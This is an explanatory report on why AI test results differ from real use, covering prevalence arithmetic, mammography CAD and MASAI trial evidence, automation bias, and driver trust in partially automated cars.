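# How test conditions for AI systems differ from real use, and how users come to trust the systems too much

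## How test inputs differ from use, and what a user can learn from experience

Developers usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before release on a set of inputs assembled for the purpose. These inputs rarely resemble the requests people make after release. The test set tends to include a fair number of every kind of case, whereas in real use a few ordinary kinds of request make up most of the traffic and difficult kinds turn up now and then. Each user sees only a small part of that traffic and has to decide from it how far to trust the system.

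Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan link the difference between testing and use to unearned trust in section 9.3 of a later, longer version of their 2018 paper, *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Measures for Interpretable Machine Learning*. They discuss explainable AI, meaning systems that give users reasons for their outputs. Participants in a controlled study, they write, see a balanced set of examples. Outside the laboratory, users may find that the system's performance varies over time, and their interactions with it may be few or one-sided. Measuring trust over a long period would then reveal trust that the system has not earned.

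They argue this but do not test it. Their one example comes from automated driving. Kraus and colleagues found that trust rose steadily as long as the automation made no errors, and that giving users information in advance prevented the drop in trust after a malfunction. This is decent evidence that an error-free record builds trust. But Kraus and colleagues studied the early phases of use, so their results cannot show what years of measurement would find.

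The gap in the evidence is closing slowly. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) repeats the point and describes many studies that still treat trust as fixed. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) lists several studies of repeated use. Kahr and colleagues followed trust through a series of legal decisions and found that it changed with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of errors. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players who used AI feedback and found that the way players engaged with it determined whether they improved or stagnated. The same 2026 paper leaves open how researchers should act on short-term findings while the long-term evidence is insufficient. The claim is therefore still a hypothesis, though a good part of it follows from arithmetic alone.

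### Why testers balance or enrich their test sets

A *balanced test set* contains roughly equal numbers of each kind of case, however often each occurs in practice. Testers make an *enriched test set*, common in medicine, by adding patients with a rare condition until it is far more frequent in the set than in any clinic. Both designs let testers measure performance on rare cases more precisely. If one patient in 200 has a disease, a tester who took patients as they came would need about 20,000 to find 100 with the disease, and could use only those 100 to measure how often the software misses it.

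The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this reasoning in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. The guidance acknowledges that a field test under real clinical conditions may be impractical for a very rare disease, because the trial would have to enrol too many patients. It also restates a legal requirement that the test set for such software include enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance in that subgroup, with a confidence interval.

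RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation from a society of regulatory professionals, describes a typical case. BriefCase is a program that flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse the lung. Its test set had 619 X-rays, 139 with the condition and 480 without. *Sensitivity*, the share of affected cases that the program flags, was 94.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.9% to 97.8%. *Specificity*, the share of unaffected cases that it does not flag, was 90.8%, with an interval from 88.1% to 93.1%. The interval for sensitivity is wider because it is based on 139 cases rather than 480, and with only a handful of affected cases it would have been too wide to be useful.

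An enriched test set doesn't show how often each result would occur in use. For example, an imaginary detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines two sets of 10,000 cases. In the first set, half the cases have the condition. In the second, the *prevalence*, the share of cases with the condition, is 0.5%, the one in 200 from above.

| | Half-and-half test set | Prevalence of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
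| Cases with the condition | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 45 |
| False alarms | 500 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 4.3% |
| Missed cases | 500 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The general formula, for any prevalence *p*, is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The detector and its overall accuracy are the same in both columns, but the sizes of the healthy and affected groups change. At 0.5% prevalence, a tenth of the healthy group is far more people than nine tenths of the affected group, so there are about 22 false alarms for every real one. Users can't see this from the overall accuracy, and someone who learned from the half-and-half test set to take each alarm seriously would trust alarms far too much in the clinic. An all-clear is much more reliable in the clinic, where it is wrong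 about one time in 1,800, compared with one time in 10 on the test set.

By the same calculation, about 75% of BriefCase's alarms on its own test set were correct. If one X-ray in a hundred showed a pneumothorax, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share would fall to about 9%. That may well be acceptable for a program that moves urgent images up the queue, but a doctor who expected three in four alarms to be real would trust them too much.

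Correcting for prevalence is easy once it is known, but sensitivity and specificity may also differ between testing and real use, which is harder to correct. In its summary of the advice on detection software, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) says that enriched test sets are useful for stress testing but need careful design to avoid bias and reflect the patients the device is intended for. If testers fill the set with large, obvious tumours, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and correcting for prevalence will not fix it.

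### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance, two terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Later work on AI still cites their review for its definitions. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, following the system's output. Lee and See place intention between the two, based on a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit.

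People who trust a system don't always use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point to saving time, reducing workload and exploring what the system can do. So a high rate of use is weak evidence of high trust. Another popular definition, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. *Trust Us* reconciles this with the definition of trust as an attitude in a simple model, where a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention. In this report, "trust" always means the attitude, and more narrowly a user's expectation that the system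 will perform a task correctly.

*Over-trust* is trust that exceeds the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. *Over-reliance* is acting on output that is wrong, or that the user should have checked. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Users can also trust a system too little, as did the paper mill operators Lee and See describe, who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. *Trust calibration* is how closely a user's trust matches the system's reliability.

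The same review describes two other properties of trust. Trust has good *resolution* when large differences in a system's capability produce large differences in trust. It has high *functional specificity* when a person trusts each function according to how well that function works, and low specificity when the person trusts all the functions based on one overall impression. A user might know how often a system is right on average and still trust it too much on one kind of task.

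Some evidence counts against blaming over-trust on gullible people. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%. One result does not settle much, but it suggests looking at the information users receive before looking at their temperament.

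Over-reliance is also hard to measure. Experimenters commonly count how often participants agree with the system's advice, or how often they switch from their first answer to the system's. Both counts work when the advice is a single label that is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they don't work for chatbots, where a reply may be partly right, the user may accept one sentence and reject the next, and influence builds up over many turns. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of over-reliance on language models, which they attribute in part to the lack of valid measures. That explanation is reasonable, but there would also be little evidence if over-reliance were rare.

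### Twenty uses without an error

Users learn about a system mostly by using it, and they see only part of its behaviour. Which part they see depends on what they ask, when they use the system and which errors they notice. This is called *selective exposure* here. Psychologists use the same term for people's preference for information that agrees with their views, but the effect described here would affect even users without that preference.

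Suppose a system gets 1% of easy requests and 40% of hard requests wrong. A test with equal numbers of each would show an error rate of 20.5%. The error rate after release depends on the system's *use distribution*, which is how often it receives each kind of input in use. If 95% of requests are easy and 5% are hard, the error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%.

In this example the test makes the system look much worse than it is in everyday use, whereas the half-and-half set made the detector's alarms look much better than they are in the clinic. A mismatch between test and use can therefore make a benchmark score either too low or too high.

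If each request has the same 5% chance of being hard, the probability that a user gets no errors in 20 uses is 0.9705 to the 20th power, or about 55%. Slightly over half of the users with no errors have never made a hard request. Their impression that the system is nearly always right is correct on average, but it doesn't tell them how the system will do on their next hard request, which has a 40% chance of failing. Hard requests cause about two thirds of all errors in use, although they are only 5% of requests.

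A balanced test measures the error rate on hard requests more precisely than a random sample of the same size. With 200 test requests, 100 of them hard, a tester can estimate that rate at 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. A random 200 requests from real use would contain about ten hard ones, and the margin would be roughly 30 points either way. If the tester knows how often each kind of request occurs in use, she can also calculate the overall error rate of 2.95% from the balanced results. The user can do neither, because she has only a running impression that mixes the two kinds of request.

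She can use a statisticians' rule of thumb to estimate how high the error rate could still be after 20 clean uses. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who had yet to see a disastrous complication from an operation. After *n* cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/*n*. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean uses is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

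A hundred uses without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. For 20 uses, the rule gives 15%. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule only for *n* above 30, but the exact figure for 20 uses, 13.9%, is close. In the example, it takes about 100 uses before 19 in 20 users have encountered an error.

The rule's critics have a point, because 3/*n* is an upper limit on the error rate and not an estimate of it. Our user's system really errs 2.95% of the time, so if she took 15% as her best guess, she would trust it far too little. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the Bayesian case for being more "candid than conservative", which means including everything one already knows in the calculation and carrying forward the whole range of uncertainty rather than only a cautious bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that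 combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a job passes through five functions of a system, each with 20 clean uses. If we set each error rate at its upper limit, the job has a better than even chance of going wrong somewhere. But if all five error rates were that high, the chance of a hundred clean uses would be about three in ten million.

For ordinary users, the Bayesian advice is only as good as their prior knowledge, which may come from advertising, a friend, or a different product. More seriously, every version of the calculation assumes that past and future uses come from the same mixture of requests. Twenty uses without an error put an upper limit on the average error rate over that mixture, but almost no limit on the error rate for hard requests if few of the twenty were hard. A user who has made one hard request and got a good answer can rule out only error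 rates above 95% for such requests, at the usual 95% confidence level.

This all assumes that users recognise every error they get. If they notice only a quarter of them, the rate of noticed errors is about 0.74%, and the share of users who have noticed no errors after 20 uses rises from 55% to 86%. It then takes about 400 uses, rather than 100, for 95% of users to notice at least one error. The upper limit on the real error rate also rises, to about 12/*n* after *n* uses without a noticed error. For 20 uses the exact limit is about 56%, so a user with that record could not rule out that the system is wrong more often than right.

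The quarter is an invented figure, and applying it equally to easy and hard requests is probably too generous. People spot mistakes most easily on subjects they already understand, which for many users will be the easy requests. A user who catches every error on easy requests and none on hard ones would catch about a third of all errors, more than the quarter assumed above. Yet she would see an error rate of just under 1% overall, and none of the errors that make up the 40% error rate on hard requests.

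### Three filters on experience

The examples combine three things that can make a user's view of a system differ from its behaviour. They are worth considering separately because each changes differently over time.

The first difference is in what users ask. The calculation above assumed that 5% of every user's requests are hard, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that one user in twenty makes only hard requests and the rest make only easy ones. The overall mixture and the 2.95% error rate in the developer's logs stay the same, but now about 78% of users see no error in 20 uses, while those making hard requests see about eight. The two groups could disagree about whether the system is any good, even though each reports its own experience accurately. More use doesn't correct this. After a thousand easy requests, a user can estimate the 1% error rate very well, but she learns nothing about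 the 40% rate until her needs change and she starts making hard requests. Users also choose questions according to what they think a good answer would prove. A later section, on how people judge a language model from a few answers, describes a formal model of that choice.

A user may also make hard requests and, by luck, see no failures. The rule of three describes this filter. It weakens with time at a predictable rate, but only slowly for rare failures, and it starts again whenever the developer changes the system, because experience with the old version is only partly evidence about the new one.

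The last filter is which errors the user notices, which depends on *ground-truth feedback*, reliable information from outside the system on whether its output was correct. Someone who asks for a restaurant's opening hours gets this feedback by going there, but someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless may wait years for it, or never connect the outcome with the answer. Without such feedback, a user may learn little more from a thousand uses than from twenty, even though the longer record feels more convincing.

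Trust probably affects the first and third filters in turn. A user who trusts a system tends to give it harder work, which exposes her to more failures, but she also tends to check its output less, so she notices a smaller share of them. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a navigation aid and a chatbot. A user who gives up on a system after an early failure stops collecting evidence, so she may still distrust it long after it has improved.

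Mohseni and colleagues expect measurement over a long period to identify unearned trust. Given enough uses, it should do so when a user has seen few errors by chance. But when the user has not yet made the requests on which the system fails, or has not noticed its errors, a monthly questionnaire about trust would only show that the user is still confident. To find out whether that confidence is misplaced, the researcher has to know the system's error rate on the requests the user has not yet made, and has to check the answers the user accepted.

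## Mammography software: test sets full of cancers and clinics with few

Breast cancer screening is a good first case because the disease is rare among the women who attend, and cancer registries eventually show which of them had it. A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. Of 429,345 screening mammograms taken in three US states from 1998 to 2002, 2,351 were from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, or between five and six per thousand.

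In those years American clinics began to use *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a digitised mammogram. It is meant to draw attention to areas that the radiologist, the doctor who reads the image, may have overlooked. The radiologist still decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests.

### From the test set to the clinic

The first of these products was R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes it as a PC with a built-in neural network, connected to a film conveyor, a light table and two monitors. R2 applied to the FDA in December 1997 and had approval by June 1998, according to beudamed's copy of the agency record.

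William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the agency's advisory panel that the program could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than readers would otherwise identify. The panel endorsed the program unanimously, as The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported. The early laboratory studies measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Those results imply a benefit for patients only if the radiologist acts on the right mark and dismisses the wrong ones.

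Reader studies test that assumption by having radiologists read the same images with and without the marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a later reader study, used 120 mammograms that radiologists had originally judged normal. In 31 of them, about a quarter, the woman was later found to have an *interval cancer*, one detected between screening rounds. With the marks, the 19 radiologists in the study recalled 42.1% of the women with cancer, up from 32.2%, and 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

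On that test set, the marks led to about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, a ratio most people would accept. If five in every thousand women had cancer, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would produce about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

Clinics took up the software anyway, though slowly at first. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. This growth shows that radiologists relied on the software a lot, but because it followed a change in payment, it is poor evidence that they trusted the software's marks.

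### What the registries recorded

The FDA approved a plan for a post-approval study of ImageChecker in February 1999, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*. The large comparisons with routine practice came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. Researchers can use these links to check every reading, including those that radiologists called normal, against later diagnoses.

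The consortium's researchers published their first comparison in 2007. It covered 222,135 women and 159 radiologists at 43 facilities. Seven facilities introduced ImageChecker during the study, so the researchers could compare their results before and after, and also with those of the 36 facilities that never used it. Specificity at the seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Biopsies increased by 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand mammograms.

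The researchers estimated that using CAD meant recalling about 157 more women to find one more cancer, close to the 140 from the reader study. The agreement is partly luck, since the reader study used only cancers that earlier readers had missed, and the figure of 157 depends on a gain in sensitivity that may not be real. Still, the agreement suggests that someone with the test results and the right prevalence could have predicted much of the disappointing performance in clinics.

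The seven facilities chose to adopt the software, so something else about them might explain the change. This is less likely because their patients and radiologists were much the same before and after adoption. Leaving out the first three months of use made little difference to the results.

A larger follow-up, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), found less harm. It covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, specificity at the centres that adopted the software fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. Radiologists may have learned to ignore more of the software's marks, newer versions may have made fewer marks, or the early adopters may have been unusual.

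Both comparisons relied mostly on film, and by then clinics were moving to digital images. In 2015 the consortium's researchers published a comparison of 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The mammograms came from 323,973 women and were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time since the last mammogram. They also separately analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read both with and without CAD, so that differences in skill between users and non-users would not affect the comparison.

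| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after adoption, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 who read both ways, 2003–2009 | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

Across all 271 radiologists, the software made no measurable difference to either figure. Among the 107, sensitivity was about six points lower with the software. The researchers urged caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and its confidence interval only just excludes no difference. The radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. But there was no clear benefit, even when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with the software.

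Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, was the only condition radiologists found more often with CAD (1.2 cases per thousand women, compared with 0.9 without it). Finding it early may prevent some invasive cancers, but it generally develops much more slowly than invasive cancer, so it is unclear how many women benefited.

### What a radiologist could learn from the marks

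In the reader study with 120 mammograms, the software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each. Nearly all marks in routine screening are false. Even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate in the literature, it would reveal about one otherwise missed cancer per thousand women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who reads 1,500 mammograms a year would see one or two such cancers in that time.

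A radiologist would soon learn that a mark means very little, so she seems unlikely to over-trust the marks. An unmarked image is easier to over-trust, because she may take it as a second opinion that nothing is there. Taplin and colleagues saw signs of this in a reader study, where radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if it contained no calcium deposits and the software had left it unmarked. The same habit could explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists, although the registry data can't confirm it.

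Radiologists correct this kind of error slowly through experience. They can usually dismiss a false mark in a moment, but a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed is found months later, perhaps at another hospital. US radiologists also often don't carry out the follow-up tests on women they recall, so they have few chances to learn how their cases ended. Of the 43 facilities in the 2007 comparison, 19 gave radiologists feedback on their performance at least twice a year and 17 did so once a year. The other seven were uncertain. An annual sensitivity figure gives a radiologist useful feedback based on actual outcomes, but it doesn't show whether she tends to miss the cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

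### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Human readers' sensitivity and specificity may differ between the test and the clinic, although prevalence calculations assume they stay the same. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to rate an enriched set of mammograms that they had personally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Compared with these ratings, the radiologists' original clinical decisions were significantly better on average and varied less from one radiologist to another.

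Reader studies measure how much software improves on unaided reading. If radiologists read worse than usual in the laboratory, the software has more mistakes to correct than it would in practice. Gur and colleagues did not test CAD, so this explanation of the gap is plausible but undemonstrated.

Rarity also changes how people search. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, describes an experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. When 20 of 40 bags contained a weapon, the volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons. When 20 of 1,000 bags contained one, they missed about 40%, although the weapons were the same.

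Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so Wolfe and his colleagues repeated the comparison with expert readers of mammograms. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how experts read the same cases in a real screening service, where cancers are rare, and in a test set where they were common. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test set. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the researchers warned against relying too heavily on any one study.

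Gur and colleagues found better performance in the clinic, but both results can be true because Evans and colleagues' figures cover only missed cancers, whereas Gur and colleagues judged sensitivity and specificity together. A radiologist who expects few cancers may demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone, which means more missed cancers but also fewer false recalls. A manufacturer could not use either result as a fixed correction to a test score.

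The prevalence effect is another reason CAD looked better in tests. A reader who knows that many of the images contain cancer has good reason to check a mark carefully. In the clinic, after seeing a few thousand false marks, she may dismiss a mark on a real cancer.

Laboratory studies don't always make software look good, though. When radiologists read digital mammograms from a large US imaging trial with and without two commercial CAD programs, they rarely changed their decisions. Their *area under the curve*, the probability of ranking a random cancer above a random healthy image, was 0.71 without the software and 0.72 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists' scores on test sets correlate only weakly with their results in practice, but the scores reflect practice better when the set contains few cancers and the cancers are hard to see.

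### When the suggestion is wrong

CAD marks are vague hints, but newer software can give a definite judgment, and radiologists may find a wrong judgment harder to dismiss than a wrong mark. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists for this bias, using 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on the standard scale for breast imaging, which runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

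| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much more accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when it was right. Even the most experienced read fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave each radiologist a short, error-free record on which to base her trust.

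These figures don't show how often a wrong suggestion changed someone's mind. The radiologists rated every mammogram with a suggestion in view, so they might have made some of the same mistakes alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of mistake by having 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate. Overall, though, the experts did better with the AI.

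The 7% is much less alarming than the figures in the table above, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Someone estimating a percentage can compromise between their own view and the software's, which a rating on a short scale doesn't allow. In pathology too, more experienced professionals depended less on the AI.

Dratsch and colleagues also used a kind of enriched test set, one with extra software errors. In the 40 mammograms after the practice round, 30% of the software's suggestions were wrong. The error rate in clinics depends on the product. For comparison, the detector imagined in the last section was wrong in 10% of cases at about the prevalence seen in clinics, but it gave a false all-clear in only one of every 2,000 cases.

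So the experiment exaggerates how many software errors a radiologist would meet, but it may not exaggerate how she would respond to each one. Someone who has just seen several bad suggestions has more reason to be wary than someone who hasn't seen a false all-clear for a year. If the prevalence effect applies to software errors as it does to weapons in luggage, radiologists might catch a smaller share of them in the clinic than in the laboratory, but an experiment with 50 mammograms can't settle this.

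### AI inside a screening programme

The best evidence for current AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which avoided the test-set problem by enrolling women aged 40 to 74 who were attending routine screening in Sweden's national programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

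In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious findings. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier analyses of the trial, 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group with no increase in false positives, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

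Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. To check that, the researchers had to wait and count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correctly calls this result *non-inferior*, meaning no worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, as epocrates reports.

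AusDoc's headline describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% cut, which is more than the trial can show. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers and 27% fewer of the subtypes other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive. Those would be the most valuable gains if they hold up, but they are based on even fewer cases.

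The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. From the published rates, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per thousand women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per thousand appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found in that time without AI. Some would have grown and become harder to treat by the next screening round, and screening is meant to find these early. Others may have grown so slowly that the woman gained nothing from finding them early. Researchers can't distinguish the two groups with two years of follow-up.

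Even interpreted cautiously, this result is very different from those of the American registries. Better software is probably part of the reason, but the studies also made different comparisons. The registries compared reading with and without the software's marks, mostly by a single reader, while MASAI compared a new way of organising the work with double reading. Older CAD had already done reasonably well in a similar comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported a randomised trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two without. One reader with CAD detected 87.2% of the cancers and two readers 87.7%, although recalls were slightly higher with CAD.

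MASAI settles the question that the 1998 tests left open, at least for one product in one country's programme. The radiologists worked with real patients at the real prevalence, so the results include any prevalence effect or automation bias during the trial. If lone readers had missed many cancers because of a low score, there should have been more interval cancers. The results don't establish what would happen in a US clinic with single reading, and US rules don't require manufacturers to run such a trial. The current rule for this class of software, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires evidence that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population but accepts a reader study as the test.

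The trial also provides little evidence about how radiologists will rely on the software after years of use. Radiologists read the mammograms at the start, and the two years of follow-up tracked the women rather than changes in the radiologists' habits. A radiologist who reads alone under this scheme knows that the score was below 10, and if the software works well, the mammograms she reads this way contain even fewer cancers than those in ordinary screening. She has good reason to expect no cancer, and year after year she will nearly always be right. She also reads fewer mammograms than before, so she may get less practice at finding cancers unaided.

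We don't know whether her attention declines under those conditions. A stable overall cancer detection rate wouldn't rule out a decline, because improvements in the software could hide it. A programme could check by recording each year how many of the cancers that the software scored low are still found by lone readers. Such cancers are rare, so even a national programme might need several years of data to detect a trend.

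## Driver assistance: trust built on uneventful miles

A driver supervising a partly automated car, like a radiologist reading mammograms that software has scored as low-risk, watches for rare mistakes by a system that is nearly always right. But the driver may have only a few seconds to catch a mistake, and she has no registry to check later for those she missed.

*Partial driving automation* combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control keeps the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to stay a set distance behind the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. SAE International, an engineering society, classifies automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (fully self-driving). This combination is level 2. The car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road at all times and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation.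 Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist work this way.

### What a thousand uneventful miles can rule out

Suppose a level 2 system has an average of one critical failure per 10,000 miles, meaning a mistake that would cause a crash unless the driver stepped in. This rate is invented for illustration. The chance of driving 1,000 miles without one is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or 90.5%, so about nine in ten drivers will not have had one by then. About 37% still won't have had one after 10,000 miles, and about 5% after 30,000 miles.

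By the rule of three, a driver who covers 1,000 miles without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one per 330 miles. Even if a car failed alarmingly often, once every 500 miles on average, about one driver in seven would cover 1,000 miles without a failure. The manufacturer could learn far more from the whole fleet. If two million owners each drive 1,000 miles and critical failures occur once every 10,000 miles on average, the fleet will have about 200,000 failures, but about 1.8 million owners will have seen none.

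Failures also cluster on certain roads. If nine in ten of them happen on the 5% of miles with crossing traffic or roadworks, the system fails about once per 560 miles there and once per 95,000 miles elsewhere. A motorway commuter could use the system for several years with very few failures and still have almost no evidence of how it would perform on her first country road. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore recommends measuring drivers' experience by the range of situations they have met as well as by distance.

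A driver learns even less about her own attention from uneventful miles. If she misses one critical failure in a hundred, she will crash about once per million miles. If she starts looking at her phone and misses five in a hundred, she will crash about once per 200,000 miles. At 10,000 assisted miles a year, that is still only one crash in 20 years, so she probably won't notice that her risk has risen fivefold. A careful driver who brakes as soon as a lorry pulls out, meanwhile, never learns whether the car would have braked by itself.

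### Trust during a simulated drive

Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, measured how trust changes during a first drive. They ran two experiments in a driving simulator at Ulm University, with 31 and 47 participants. The simulated car had level 3 automation, which drives the car in the conditions it was designed for and prompts the driver to take over when those conditions end. Participants played a tablet game while the car drove, although the researchers had told them they were still responsible for supervising it.

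The first experiment was a 23-mile simulated drive with seven automated overtaking manoeuvres. After each one, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of them, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. The second experiment left out the requests to take over and varied what participants knew beforehand. Some learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The others heard only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong.

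| Group | Start | Before the malfunction | Just after it | Next rating | End of main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction | 4.88 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, not told | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, told | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

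Trust rose while the car drove without errors, fell after a malfunction and had recovered by the next rating. In the first experiment, the two groups finished the main drive with similar trust, although one of them had just seen the car fail. The drivers may have regained trust too quickly, but they could reasonably take it as a good sign that the car had handled the malfunction safely. Level 2 systems don't always handle their failures safely.

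Requests to take over had a less consistent effect on trust. It dipped briefly after the first request. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 after a second request, which followed the main drive, and was 5.02 when the experiment ended. That was almost as low as at the start, even though the car was working as designed. Kraus and colleagues leave open whether trust would have recovered with more driving.

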